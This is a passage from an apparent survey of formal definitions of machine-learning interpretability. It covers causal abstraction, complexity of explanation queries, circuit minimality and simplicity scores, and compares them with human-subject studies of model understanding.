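For example, u fails on the base input (0, 1) and source input (1, 0). The algorithm takes a = 1 from the source, keeps b = 1 and outputs 1. Model B stores (1, 1) for the base and (1, 0) for the source, so overwriting the first bit with the source's value changes nothing, and the model still outputs 0. The spare copy would pass a probing test, but it fails this one because overwriting it never affects the output. Its results still match the algorithm's in 75% of the tests, because the output is often the same whatever a is. Interchange accuracy therefore needs a baseline, as probe accuracy does.

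In the last row, the experimenter intervenes on something that isn't stored in any single place. *Causal Abstraction* allows this through distributed interchange interventions, which use an invertible translation map to new variables and back again. For Model B, the map is

(r₁, r₂) → (r₁ XOR r₂, r₂),

which turns the stored (u, b) into (a, b) and is its own inverse. To set a to the source's value a′, the experimenter translates the register into (a, b), replaces a with a′ and translates back, which leaves (a′ XOR b, b) in the register. Model B then outputs b AND NOT (a′ XOR b). If b = 0, this is 0, and if b = 1, it is a′, so the output is always "a′ AND b", as the algorithm requires. Setting b to b′ changes both stored bits, to (a XOR b′, b′), and gives "a AND b′". Setting both gives "a′ AND b′". With this map, Model B matches the algorithm under every intervention on its two variables.

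The map has to be nonlinear. If a weighted sum w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ depended on a alone, it would have the same value for the registers (0, 0) and (1, 1), where a = 0, so w₁ = −w₂. It would also have the same value for (1, 0) and (0, 1), where a = 1, so w₁ = w₂. Both weights would then be zero, and the sum wouldn't depend on a at all. An experimenter who allowed only linear maps would conclude that Model B doesn't compute "a AND b" from separate variables for a and b, while one who allowed XOR would conclude that it does.

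Interventions also rule out the translation that confuses a with b, because the algorithm and the network run on the same inputs. If someone matches Model A's first stored bit with the algorithm's b, the base (1, 1) and source (1, 0) give an output of 1 from the network and 0 from the algorithm. But the test doesn't measure how hard the map is to find or use. With the secret key, the inverse of the scrambling is a valid translation map, so the version of Model B that stores a scrambled register passes just as Model A does.

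### Who specifies the user's concepts

To apply any of these definitions, someone first has to say how the user thinks. Causal abstraction requires an algorithm, Pan and Zhang's definition requires a human process, and the four symmetries require a vocabulary and a class of functions, which the position paper assumes "to be given". One might object that the definitions leave out the hardest part of the problem.

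Barbiero and colleagues answer that a definition can be exact and still depend on the user. They compare their premises to Euclid's postulates, since changing either produces a different but consistent theory. Once the premises are fixed, whether a model meets them is a mathematical question that needs no user study. They reserve user studies for choosing the premises and deciding how to present the results. They reply the same way to Murphy's claim that no universal definition will ever exist. The user is a variable in three of their four symmetries, so the same definition can give different results for different users.

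This is a fairly good answer for vocabulary, because users can supply a concept without defining it. In the Standard Interpretable Model, people need only say which of two objects is rounder, and the computer looks for a direction in the model's internal state that gives the same order. Pan and Zhang ask even less of users, who only have to recognise a concept the network has already learned. They criticise methods that require a list of concepts in advance, because these perform poorly if an important concept is missing. The plain concept model's poor perplexity in the story experiment fits that criticism.

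The class of functions is harder to specify. Barbiero and colleagues say their language models meet the third premise because the step from concepts to tokens is linear. With 623 concepts and 2,000 tokens, that step has about 1.2 million weights. It passes the formal test for a user who "reasons linearly", but no person could work through it. The premise therefore needs to limit the number of terms as well as their form, and we can't derive the right limit for a human reader from mathematics alone.

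## Interpretability as the cost of answering questions about a model

Nobody can work through 1.2 million weights by hand, but a computer may answer a particular question about them in a moment. Some researchers therefore define interpretability by how much work it takes to answer questions about a model. One approach measures the computation required. Another measures how simple the model is, assuming that people need less effort to follow a simple one.

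### Questions about a single prediction

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that lets a model accept or reject papers. A rejected author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or which of its features were enough for the rejection, or how often the model accepts papers of a certain kind. Barceló and colleagues turn these into three queries about models with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output:

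- **Minimum change required:** can someone change the output by flipping at most k features?
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** is there a set of at most k features whose values fix the output, whatever the other features are?
- **Count completions:** given values for some features, how many ways of filling in the rest give the output 1?

Suppose a lender uses a perceptron, a model that adds up weighted features and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. This one gives 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings and 2 for a long-held account, subtracts 2 for a missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 6. An applicant with a steady job, savings, a long-held account and no missed payment scores 10.

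Changing these features would lower the score by 5, 3, 2 and 2 points respectively. A rejection requires a drop of more than 4, so losing the job is enough, and the minimum change is one feature. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we keep the most important features fixed and let the rest take their worst values. The job alone guarantees only 5 − 2 = 3 points, but the job and savings guarantee 8 − 2 = 6, so the smallest sufficient reason has two features. Both answers only require ranking the features, which is quick even with thousands of them.

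A ranking doesn't give the number of combinations that reach the threshold. Applicants with a job need at least 1 more point from the other three features, and listing all eight combinations shows that five provide it. With 60 free features, there would be more than 10¹⁸ combinations to list.

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input, which here includes the model:

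- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size, such as n³.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which anyone can check a "yes" in polynomial time, given a suitable certificate.
- coNP contains the problems for which anyone can check a "no" in this way.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if the checker could also solve any NP problem in one step.
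- #P contains the problems of counting how many certificates an NP problem has.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Researchers strongly believe, but have not proved, that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the complete problems of the last four classes.

Barceló and colleagues define one class of models as strictly more interpretable than another for a given query if the query lies in some complexity class K₁ for the first and is hard for a strictly larger class K₂ for the second. They compare perceptrons with multilayer perceptrons, which are ordinary neural networks, and with free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin.

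| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a given sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Counting is easy for diagrams because each path to an output covers a known number of inputs, and we can add these up. The smallest sufficient reason is harder to find. The tests on an input's own path are always sufficient, but a smaller set may combine tests from several branches, and the number of sets to try grows exponentially. For a neural network, even checking one set is hard, because some unusual combination of the other features might change the output.

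Neural networks never do better than the other two classes, which agrees with the common belief that they are less interpretable. But the ranking of diagrams and perceptrons depends on the query. They tie on the minimum change, perceptrons do better on sufficient reasons, and diagrams do better on counting. The perceptron's weakness at counting is fairly mild, because a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to any desired accuracy, and another can compute it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers, as in the loan example.

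These classes don't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the queries are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer theory, which treats k as a small parameter, to show that certain networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than similar ones with 36. They show this at least for the minimum change, and under a further unproved assumption. The theorem doesn't rank 6 layers against 12. Each new type of model also needs its own analysis. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies the same kinds of query for ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) does so for models that add up a separate term for each feature.

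### Questions about a whole model

So far the queries have been local, which means that they concern one prediction. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, also pose global ones. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that fixes the output for every possible input. One might expect the smallest such set to be harder to find, but that is true only for perceptrons:

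| Model | Smallest sufficient reason, one prediction | Smallest sufficient reason, whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Decision diagrams | NP-complete | P |
| Perceptrons | P | coNP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptrons | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

A whole model has only one minimal sufficient reason, the set of features that affect the output for at least one input, whereas a single prediction can have exponentially many. We can therefore find the model's reason by testing the features one at a time. This test is hard for a perceptron. If the weights are whole numbers and the threshold is T, a feature with weight 1 affects the output only if some of the other weights add up to exactly T − 1. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete.

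However, the global answer may not be very informative. It omits only features that never matter, so it often includes nearly every feature, as *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) points out. The paper studies a looser requirement, that the chosen features preserve the output with probability at least δ when the other features vary at random.

For a single prediction, this probability can fall when we fix more features. For example, "a AND b" outputs 0 on the input (1, 0). If both bits vary, the output is 0 with probability 75%, but if we fix a = 1, the probability drops to 50%. An algorithm that removes one feature at a time can therefore stop too early. The global version averages the probability over all inputs, and this average never falls as we fix more features. For "a AND b", the average is 62.5% with no bits fixed, 75% with either bit fixed and 100% with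 both fixed.

This difference greatly affects the computation required. For decision trees, finding a minimal set (one with no smaller sufficient set inside it) is NP-hard for a single prediction but takes polynomial time for the whole model. If the random values come from a fixed dataset, the global result holds for any model, including neural networks. In that case, Bassan and colleagues can also find a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, but they prove that no bounded approximation is feasible for single predictions. The guarantee for neural networks covers only combinations of features that occur in the dataset.

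### Finding circuits

Researchers who study a network's internal states often want to know which components produce a certain behaviour. They look for a circuit, a subset of the components that still reproduces the behaviour when the experimenter fixes the values of the rest. They usually consider smaller circuits more interpretable, but a circuit can be minimal in several senses. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates four of them with a toy model. Its six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂ and 0, and its output is the XOR of all six. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂.

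| Kind of minimal circuit | What breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component | Components 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component | Components 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components | Components 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | As above, and no smaller circuit works | Component 1 |

Adolfi and colleagues, who introduced the quasi-minimal kind in 2025, showed that it takes few checks to find. If we remove the components one at a time in some order, a single removal must at some point break the behaviour, because the full model reproduces it and the empty one doesn't. A binary search finds such a point in a number of checks that grows with the logarithm of the number of components, or about 10 checks for 1,000 components. Hadad and colleagues' algorithm for a locally minimal circuit may need a number of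 checks that grows with the square, or on the order of a million for the same model. But a quasi-minimal circuit can be a poor explanation, as in the example, where four of the five components cancel one another out.

Each check can also take a lot of computation. To guarantee that a circuit matches the network throughout a continuous region of inputs, Hadad and colleagues give both to a verifier, a program that tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount. They could certify their circuits on standard vision models, whereas even tiny changes to the input broke circuits that researchers had checked only on samples. For language models, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method whose running time grows at most roughly with the square of the number of locations in the model that it considers. A fast method may still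 return a circuit that is far from minimal.

### Scoring simplicity

Simplicity scores avoid these searches, because they require only a description of the model and some data. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, score algorithms that produce if-then rules. The score is a weighted average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Predictivity is 1 minus the model's error divided by the error of a naive guess, such as the mean.
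- Stability is the overlap between the rule sets that the algorithm learns from two separate samples, 2|R ∩ R′| / (|R| + |R′|).
- Simplicity compares the total length of the rules, counted in conditions, with that of the simplest competitor. A model with twice as many conditions as the simplest one gets 0.5.

These are some of their results for predicting ozone levels from the weather, with equal weights:

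| Algorithm | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Covering Algorithm | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Regression tree | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| RuleFit | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

*Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020), which presents SIRUS, calls these three properties minimum requirements for an interpretable model. An average doesn't treat them as requirements, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. The Covering Algorithm, for example, comes second even though it learns mostly different rules from each sample. Predictivity is also odd to include, since a model can become more accurate without becoming easier to understand. The score also depends on which algorithms are compared. Adding one with half as many conditions as the simplest one here would lower SIRUS's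 score to about 0.58. Margot and Luta acknowledge that their score is meaningful only for comparisons, and that it treats 100 rules with one condition each as being as simple as one rule with 100 conditions.

Total length also ignores the order in which people take a model in. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, build a model in small steps, such as changing one weight or adding one split to a tree. They score a path of K steps by the errors of the models along the way:

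L = γ·c(m₁) + γ²·c(m₂) + … + γᴷ·c(m_K),

where c(m_k) is the error after step k. A lower L means a more interpretable path, and a model gets the score of its best path. A large γ favours models that need few steps, while a small γ favours paths that are accurate from the start.

In their example, the most accurate linear model predicts a child's age as 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight, in normalised units. A reader can learn this model height first or weight first. A third, greedy path takes the most accurate step available each time and ends at a slightly different model. The last two columns apply the formula to their errors:

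| Path | Error after step 1 | Error after step 2 | L for γ = 1 | L for γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height first | 1.13 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 36.3 |
| Weight first | 4.74 | 0.25 | 4.99 | 72.4 |
| Greedy | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 43.2 |

Starting with weight is confusing because the first step implies that heavier children are younger. With γ = 1, the greedy path is the most interpretable of the three, but its final error is 0.39 instead of 0.25. With γ = 10, the height-first path is both more interpretable and more accurate. The same method distinguishes between two decision trees that each have three splits and two errors, because only one is fairly accurate after its first split.

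The method measures each step against the data, but someone trying to understand a finished model might care more about how closely each step approximates that model. The method also depends on what counts as a step. *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models* (2019), a companion paper, treats the definition of a step as a modelling choice that reflects what a particular user finds simple.

### Whether simple models are easy to understand

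Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, argues that simplicity isn't a single property. He compares linear models with decision trees, both of which textbooks describe as interpretable. People grasp a linear model through the form of its equation: a change in one input has the same effect everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at every point. A tree divides the inputs into regions, and no one can infer its behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another. Räz finds no mathematical property, such as continuity, that could explain why both are interpretable, and the only functions in both families are constants.

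He also discusses MARS, a method that combines the two approaches. To choose a model, it adds a penalty for the number of variables to a penalty for the number of splits, and no theory determines how to weigh them. Any single scale of simplicity presumably requires a similar choice. A simple kind of model can also represent something complicated. For example, a tree of unlimited size can fit any finite dataset perfectly. And a short description can be hard to understand. The code for a cipher may fit on one page, but few people could predict its output.

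Räz thinks we can say fairly clearly what makes models of one particular class interpretable. This would justify using a simplicity score to compare two trees, but not to compare a tree with a linear model. Complexity classes allow us to compare a tree with a linear model, but only for a chosen query. The queries about minimal sets also assume that smaller explanations are better, which has to be tested in experiments with people.

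### Worst cases and trained models

Barceló and colleagues concede that their analysis concerns the worst case. If a query is NP-complete for neural networks, then some networks are presumably hard to explain, but the ones people train may be much easier. Their definition also compares only classes of models, so it can't be used to score an individual one.

One reply is that the classes still indicate what existing tools can do. Bassan and colleagues note that finding the smallest global sufficient reason for a neural network takes only one or a few calls to a verifier per feature. When finding the smallest sufficient reason for a single prediction, the number of calls can grow exponentially, so even a very fast verifier wouldn't help. This is a good reason to take the distinction seriously, although the exponential figure is itself a worst case.

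Other researchers change the question. A sufficient reason for an image classifier normally has to hold even if the remaining pixels are noise that no camera would produce. *Hard to Explain* (2024) restricts the queries to inputs from a given context. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) studies when algorithms can at least approximate the answers.

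Quick computation doesn't guarantee a readable answer either. A computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision by a perceptron with 10,000 features, but that reason might contain 4,000 of them. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one, and describe their work as a study of how well a formal notion matches common beliefs.

### Answers that exist but are infeasible to compute

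In the keyed version of the two-register example, Model A stores a 128-bit input x, while Model B stores K(x), which is x scrambled with a secret 128-bit key. Model B could be a neural network, because a cipher is a circuit of logic gates, and Barceló and colleagues prove that one can quickly convert any such circuit into an equivalent multilayer perceptron.

Only one input produces each register, so "What was the first bit of x?" always has a correct answer, and the register determines it. The cost of finding that answer depends on the reader:

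- Someone with the key can unscramble the register almost immediately, so for them Model B is about as interpretable as Model A.
- Someone with only registers and a few known inputs has to try keys. At 10¹⁸ keys per second, it would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. For this reader, Model B is uninterpretable with respect to x.
- Someone with the parameters can run the later steps, which undo the scrambling, and look for x among the intermediate values. This is easy unless the builder has merged the steps so that x never appears.

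The mutual information between the register and x is 128 bits in all three cases, if we treat the key as a fixed part of the model.

Even full access to the parameters may not be enough to answer other questions. Suppose a builder encrypts a fixed message with a random 128-bit key, stores the message and the ciphertext in a network, and destroys the key. The network encrypts the message using its input as the key, and outputs 1 if the result matches the stored ciphertext and 0 otherwise. Anyone can quickly compute the output for any input. Almost every input gives 0, but the original key gives 1, so there is a minimum change that would turn a given 0 into a 1. Finding that change would require breaking the cipher.

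Complexity classes alone don't establish these conclusions. They describe how the required computation grows with input size, but a 128-bit key has a fixed size, and a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy for most keys. The evidence that good ciphers are hard to break is that cryptographers have tried and found no practical shortcut. For a particular model, an estimate of the number of steps is therefore more useful than a complexity class.

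A definition based only on the existence of information doesn't account for these costs. A proof that the register determines x shows that the information is there, which is useful because no computation can recover information that the register lacks. Showing that a reader can find x also requires a method, an estimate of its cost, and a statement of what the reader already knows.

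## Whether formal measures predict what people understand

A count of bits, conditions or computing steps is a proxy for human understanding, and Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to check such proxies against people before relying on them. Researchers usually do this by changing one formal property of a model or explanation, keeping the rest the same, and measuring how well people perform.

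### Fewer inputs and visible weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two features (floor area and the number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw a black box. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded predictions for the ten ordinary test apartments, so only the presentation differed.

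In the first experiment, about 250 people saw each presentation. They guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw two features and the weights guessed the model's predictions best. People who saw all eight features and the weights guessed worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. They had all the information they needed to calculate the prediction exactly, so the result counts against the idea that access to a model's parameters makes it understandable. They might have succeeded with a calculator and more time, which is why Lipton's definition of simulatability mentions reasonable time.

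Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. People who saw the simple, visible model followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5), although on average they would have done better by simply copying the model's predictions.

Visible weights also made people worse at correcting a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 per bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so in a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. People who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who saw a black box (p = 0.003). The result was the same with 750 new participants and prices one-tenth as high. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, in which 1,000 people gave their own estimates before they saw the model.

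Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. They warned some of the 800 participants in the fourth experiment that the combination of rooms was unusual. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model if they had not been warned, but there was no significant difference among those who had. This supports the explanation fairly well, though all four experiments used lay people and a single pricing task.

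A formal measure can predict understanding better when it closely matches the task. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted the operations needed to run a model on one input and tested 1,000 people on models that researchers usually consider interpretable. As the count rose, people became less accurate, both when they ran the model themselves and when they predicted the effect of a small change to the input. This supports definitions based on how much computation a model requires, though the result is expected, since the measure counts the steps that participants had to carry out.

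### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Simplicity scores usually count rules or conditions, which treats each one as about equally hard to follow. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested several kinds of complexity separately. Participants read if-then rules about what an alien would like to eat or which medicine it needed. They had no prior knowledge of aliens, so they had to use the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change to the input would affect it. The team recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk but analysed only 367, mainly because many failed the practice questions.

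| Change to the rules | Extra time per answer, medicine | Extra time per answer, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more newly defined concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each line's output | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 s (not significant) | 0.9 s (not significant) |

A new concept therefore slowed readers as much as five or six extra lines did. The effect of length was statistically clear in only one of the two stories. The paper's text says this was the food story, but its table of results points to the medicine story. The effect of new concepts counts against Margot and Luta's simplicity score, which measures only total length, and partly confirms Doshi-Velez and Kim's guess that the number of "cognitive chunks" matters.

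Unexpectedly, people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a recurring condition each time than when the rules named it once and reused the name, as a programmer normally would. Lage and colleagues suggest that the names made the rules harder to scan, and that highlighting might remove the problem.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this is why the effects appeared in response time instead. If they are right, a study that records only accuracy could miss a difference in difficulty. The type of question did affect accuracy. People made more mistakes when judging the effect of a change than when predicting a recommendation, and in the experiments on length the first task also took them 14 to 21 seconds longer.

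### When machine-learned rules help and when they harm

Difficult explanations can make people less accurate as well as slower. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) defines the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who study it minus the accuracy of people who study only examples, and calls the explanation harmful if the effect is negative.

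They first taught people machine-learned rules for noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect in three trials, partly because many adults already played well. They then disguised the game as one about capturing islands and resources. From 90 Mechanical Turk participants, they selected 58 with middling initial scores and split them evenly into two groups. Both groups practised on nine positions with the correct answers, and one group also saw explanations based on the learned rules.

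| Positions | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Winnable in one move | No significant effect |
| Winnable in two moves | Better results than learning from examples alone (p = 0.028) |
| Winnable in three moves | Results fell after people saw the explanations (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. First, a rule helps only if applying it takes less effort than solving the problem unaided, and the rule for one-move wins saves no effort. Second, a rule does harm if people have to find it among too many possible rules. By their count, each clause of a rule can take 4 × 2³ = 32 forms, or 5 bits. The three-move strategy has seven clauses, so it takes 35 bits to specify. The Mechanical Turk participants' written descriptions of their own play suggested a limit of about two clauses, or 10 bits.

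This is one of the few attempts to state a human limit in a form that can be converted into bits, but the evidence for it is thin. Ai and colleagues estimated the limit from people in the same sample, so the failure on three-move wins isn't an independent test of it. The benefit for two-move wins would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three kinds of position, though the harm would. A follow-up with students had usable data from only nine participants.

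If the harm is real, several of the information measures can't represent it. Usable information and conditional mutual information are never negative, so the lowest score they can give a confusing explanation is zero, even if it leaves people worse off, as the eight visible weights also seem to have done. Dhurandhar and colleagues' δ can represent such harm because it can exceed 1.

The written answers also show a difference between choosing the right move and being able to explain it. None of the participants described the three-move strategy well. Yet the students chose the right move in about 70% of the three-move positions they had to describe, even though the experimenters preferred to ask about moves that had been wrong or hesitant.

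### Whether explanations help people predict a model

By 2020, researchers had many methods for explaining a model's outputs but little evidence that the explanations helped anyone predict those outputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five methods on models that classified text or rows of a table. Participants predicted a model's output for new inputs or for altered versions of inputs they had seen. Only two methods clearly helped. LIME did so with tables, and a method that compares each case with typical examples did so with altered inputs. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped, which is evidence against using ratings to measure how well people understand a model.

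Colin and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran similar tests of heat maps on image classifiers with 1,150 people. The heat maps helped people notice that one classifier relied on the background and learn how another told leaves apart, but they didn't help with a harder set of photographs. Standard measures of how faithful a heat map is to the model poorly predicted how useful it was.

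The same approach works for single units inside a network. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed people images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine vision models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014. So a more accurate model doesn't necessarily have units that are easier for people to understand. But the test covers only one unit at a time, and a model may store a concept across many units.

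### Language models as writers and judges of explanations

Studies with people are expensive, so researchers increasingly ask language models to write explanations and to judge them. Muggleton and colleagues tested both practices in a 2025 trial. They wanted to teach people to find a fault in as few tests as possible. Suppose one of eight components is faulty. A test that splits them into two groups of four yields 1 bit, while a test that checks only one component yields just 0.54 bits on average. They scored each test a participant chose by the information it would yield, as a share of what the best available test would yield.

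A learning program first found this strategy as logical rules. Language models then turned the rules into plain English, and DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini scored the results using three other prompts. They gave these texts higher scores than hand-written templates from two earlier studies, including the templates that had helped some people with the island game.

Of the trial's 144 participants, 40 learned from examples with feedback, 62 also read the machine-written texts, and 42 read short texts by experts instead. All participants then chose tests for electrical circuits, water pipes and searches of an ordered list. The groups didn't differ significantly on any of the three tasks (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41). With groups this small, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, so it shows only that the machine-written texts had no large one.

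Muggleton and colleagues then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first question, and found that the experts' texts led to better choices on circuits than either examples alone or the machine-written texts. They attribute this to length, since the experts' texts stated the core rule briefly and the judges didn't penalise long texts. That is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory and needs confirming in a new trial.

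The trial suggests that high scores from language-model judges don't guarantee that people learn anything. The judges used the experts' texts as reference answers and didn't score them against the other texts, so the trial doesn't show that they ranked the two kinds of text wrongly. More direct evidence against the judges came before the trial, when the researchers had to reject several high-scoring explanations for one of the three lessons because the explanations ignored the structure of the circuit. All three judges date from early 2025, and newer models may avoid such errors, but only another trial with people could show whether their scores predict learning.

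Researchers usually test labels for features inside language models by forward simulation, with a language model in place of the person. McCann cites two findings that cast doubt on the resulting scores. Heap and colleagues found that features from a language model with random weights score about as well as features from a trained one, so a good score doesn't show that the model has learned anything. Huang and colleagues found that a high score doesn't necessarily predict what happens when an experimenter changes the feature.

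McCann's own measure is the information that a label supplies about which feature it belongs to. The labels supply 61.8% of the information needed to identify a feature in Gemma 2 2B and 80.9% in Pythia 70M. If the measure tracks understanding, people who read a label should confuse Gemma's features more often than Pythia's. Nobody seems to have tested this. Experimenters could give people a label and ask which of two similar features it describes. The experimenters would have to match the features for topic, because the Gemma labels cover many features from the same area of grammar.

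### How far the metrics have outrun the tests

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how many measures still need such tests. It reviews 362 publications on metrics that score explanations without human participants, and sorts the metrics into 41 groups. It classifies each group by the quality it measures, the type of explanation it suits and how much context the evaluation needs. The classification doesn't cover whether a metric predicts human performance, so researchers have to look for that evidence metric by metric.

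Dembinsky and colleagues call evaluation with people the gold standard for whether explanations help people, but not for whether explanations are faithful to the model. If a heat map for a photograph of a dog highlights the grass, it may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model relies on grass, and nobody can tell which by looking at it. A faithfulness metric could therefore be right even when human judges disagree with it. These metrics also need to be tested, and Sun proposes a framework for testing the reliability of metrics for chains of thought.

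### Comparing information with simulatability

Experiments with people show how certain people performed on certain tasks, so they can't establish that one definition of interpretability is correct. Somebody who defines interpretability as the existence of information can accept every result above and say that the definition was never meant to predict performance. That position is consistent, but it gives up the claim that a high score will help a doctor or an auditor. An experiment also can't refute somebody who uses "interpretability" to mean performance. The apartment experiments are still a problem for anyone who wants a single score, because the presentation that was best for predicting the model was not the best for correcting it.

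An experiment can, however, test whether a particular measure predicts a particular kind of performance. None of the studies above compared the information in a model's internal state with people's ability to predict the model's output from that state. A small experiment could do so. Take three models that each store nine independent fair bits and output 1 for exactly half of the possible registers:

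| Model's output is 1 when | Mutual information between register and output | Usable by a logistic readout | Work for a person who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fourth bit is 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | Read one bit |
| The second and seventh bits differ | 1 bit | 0 bits | Compare two bits |
| The positions of the bits that are 1 add up to at least 23 | 1 bit | 1 bit | Add up to nine numbers |

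Participants would see a register for ten seconds and predict the output. Guessing would give 50% accuracy for every model, and the answers would be hard to memorise because there are 512 possible registers.

If mutual information predicts simulatability, people will do equally well on all three models. If usable information for logistic readouts predicts it, they will do well on the first and third models but have to guess on the second. If the number of steps predicts it, they will do best on the first model and worst on the third. With 50 people per model, and individual accuracies that vary by about 15 percentage points around the average, the experiment could reliably detect a gap of 8 or 9 points between models.

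A second group of participants should see 20 registers with their outputs instead of the rule. For the second model, these examples are enough in principle to identify the right pair of bits, because any given wrong pair has only about a one-in-a-million chance of fitting all 20. But people would have to consider 36 pairs, and many would probably fail. The relevant measure here is the length of Voita and Titov's online code, because people have to learn the rule from examples.

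Models that generate images or text need a different task, because their output isn't a single answer. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021) extends simulatability to such models and tries to show people the whole model, whereas most prediction tasks reveal only part of it. Researchers could give people two versions of a generative model whose internal states are recodings of each other, as in Models A and B. The mutual information would be the same for both, so it couldn't explain any difference in how well people reconstruct examples.
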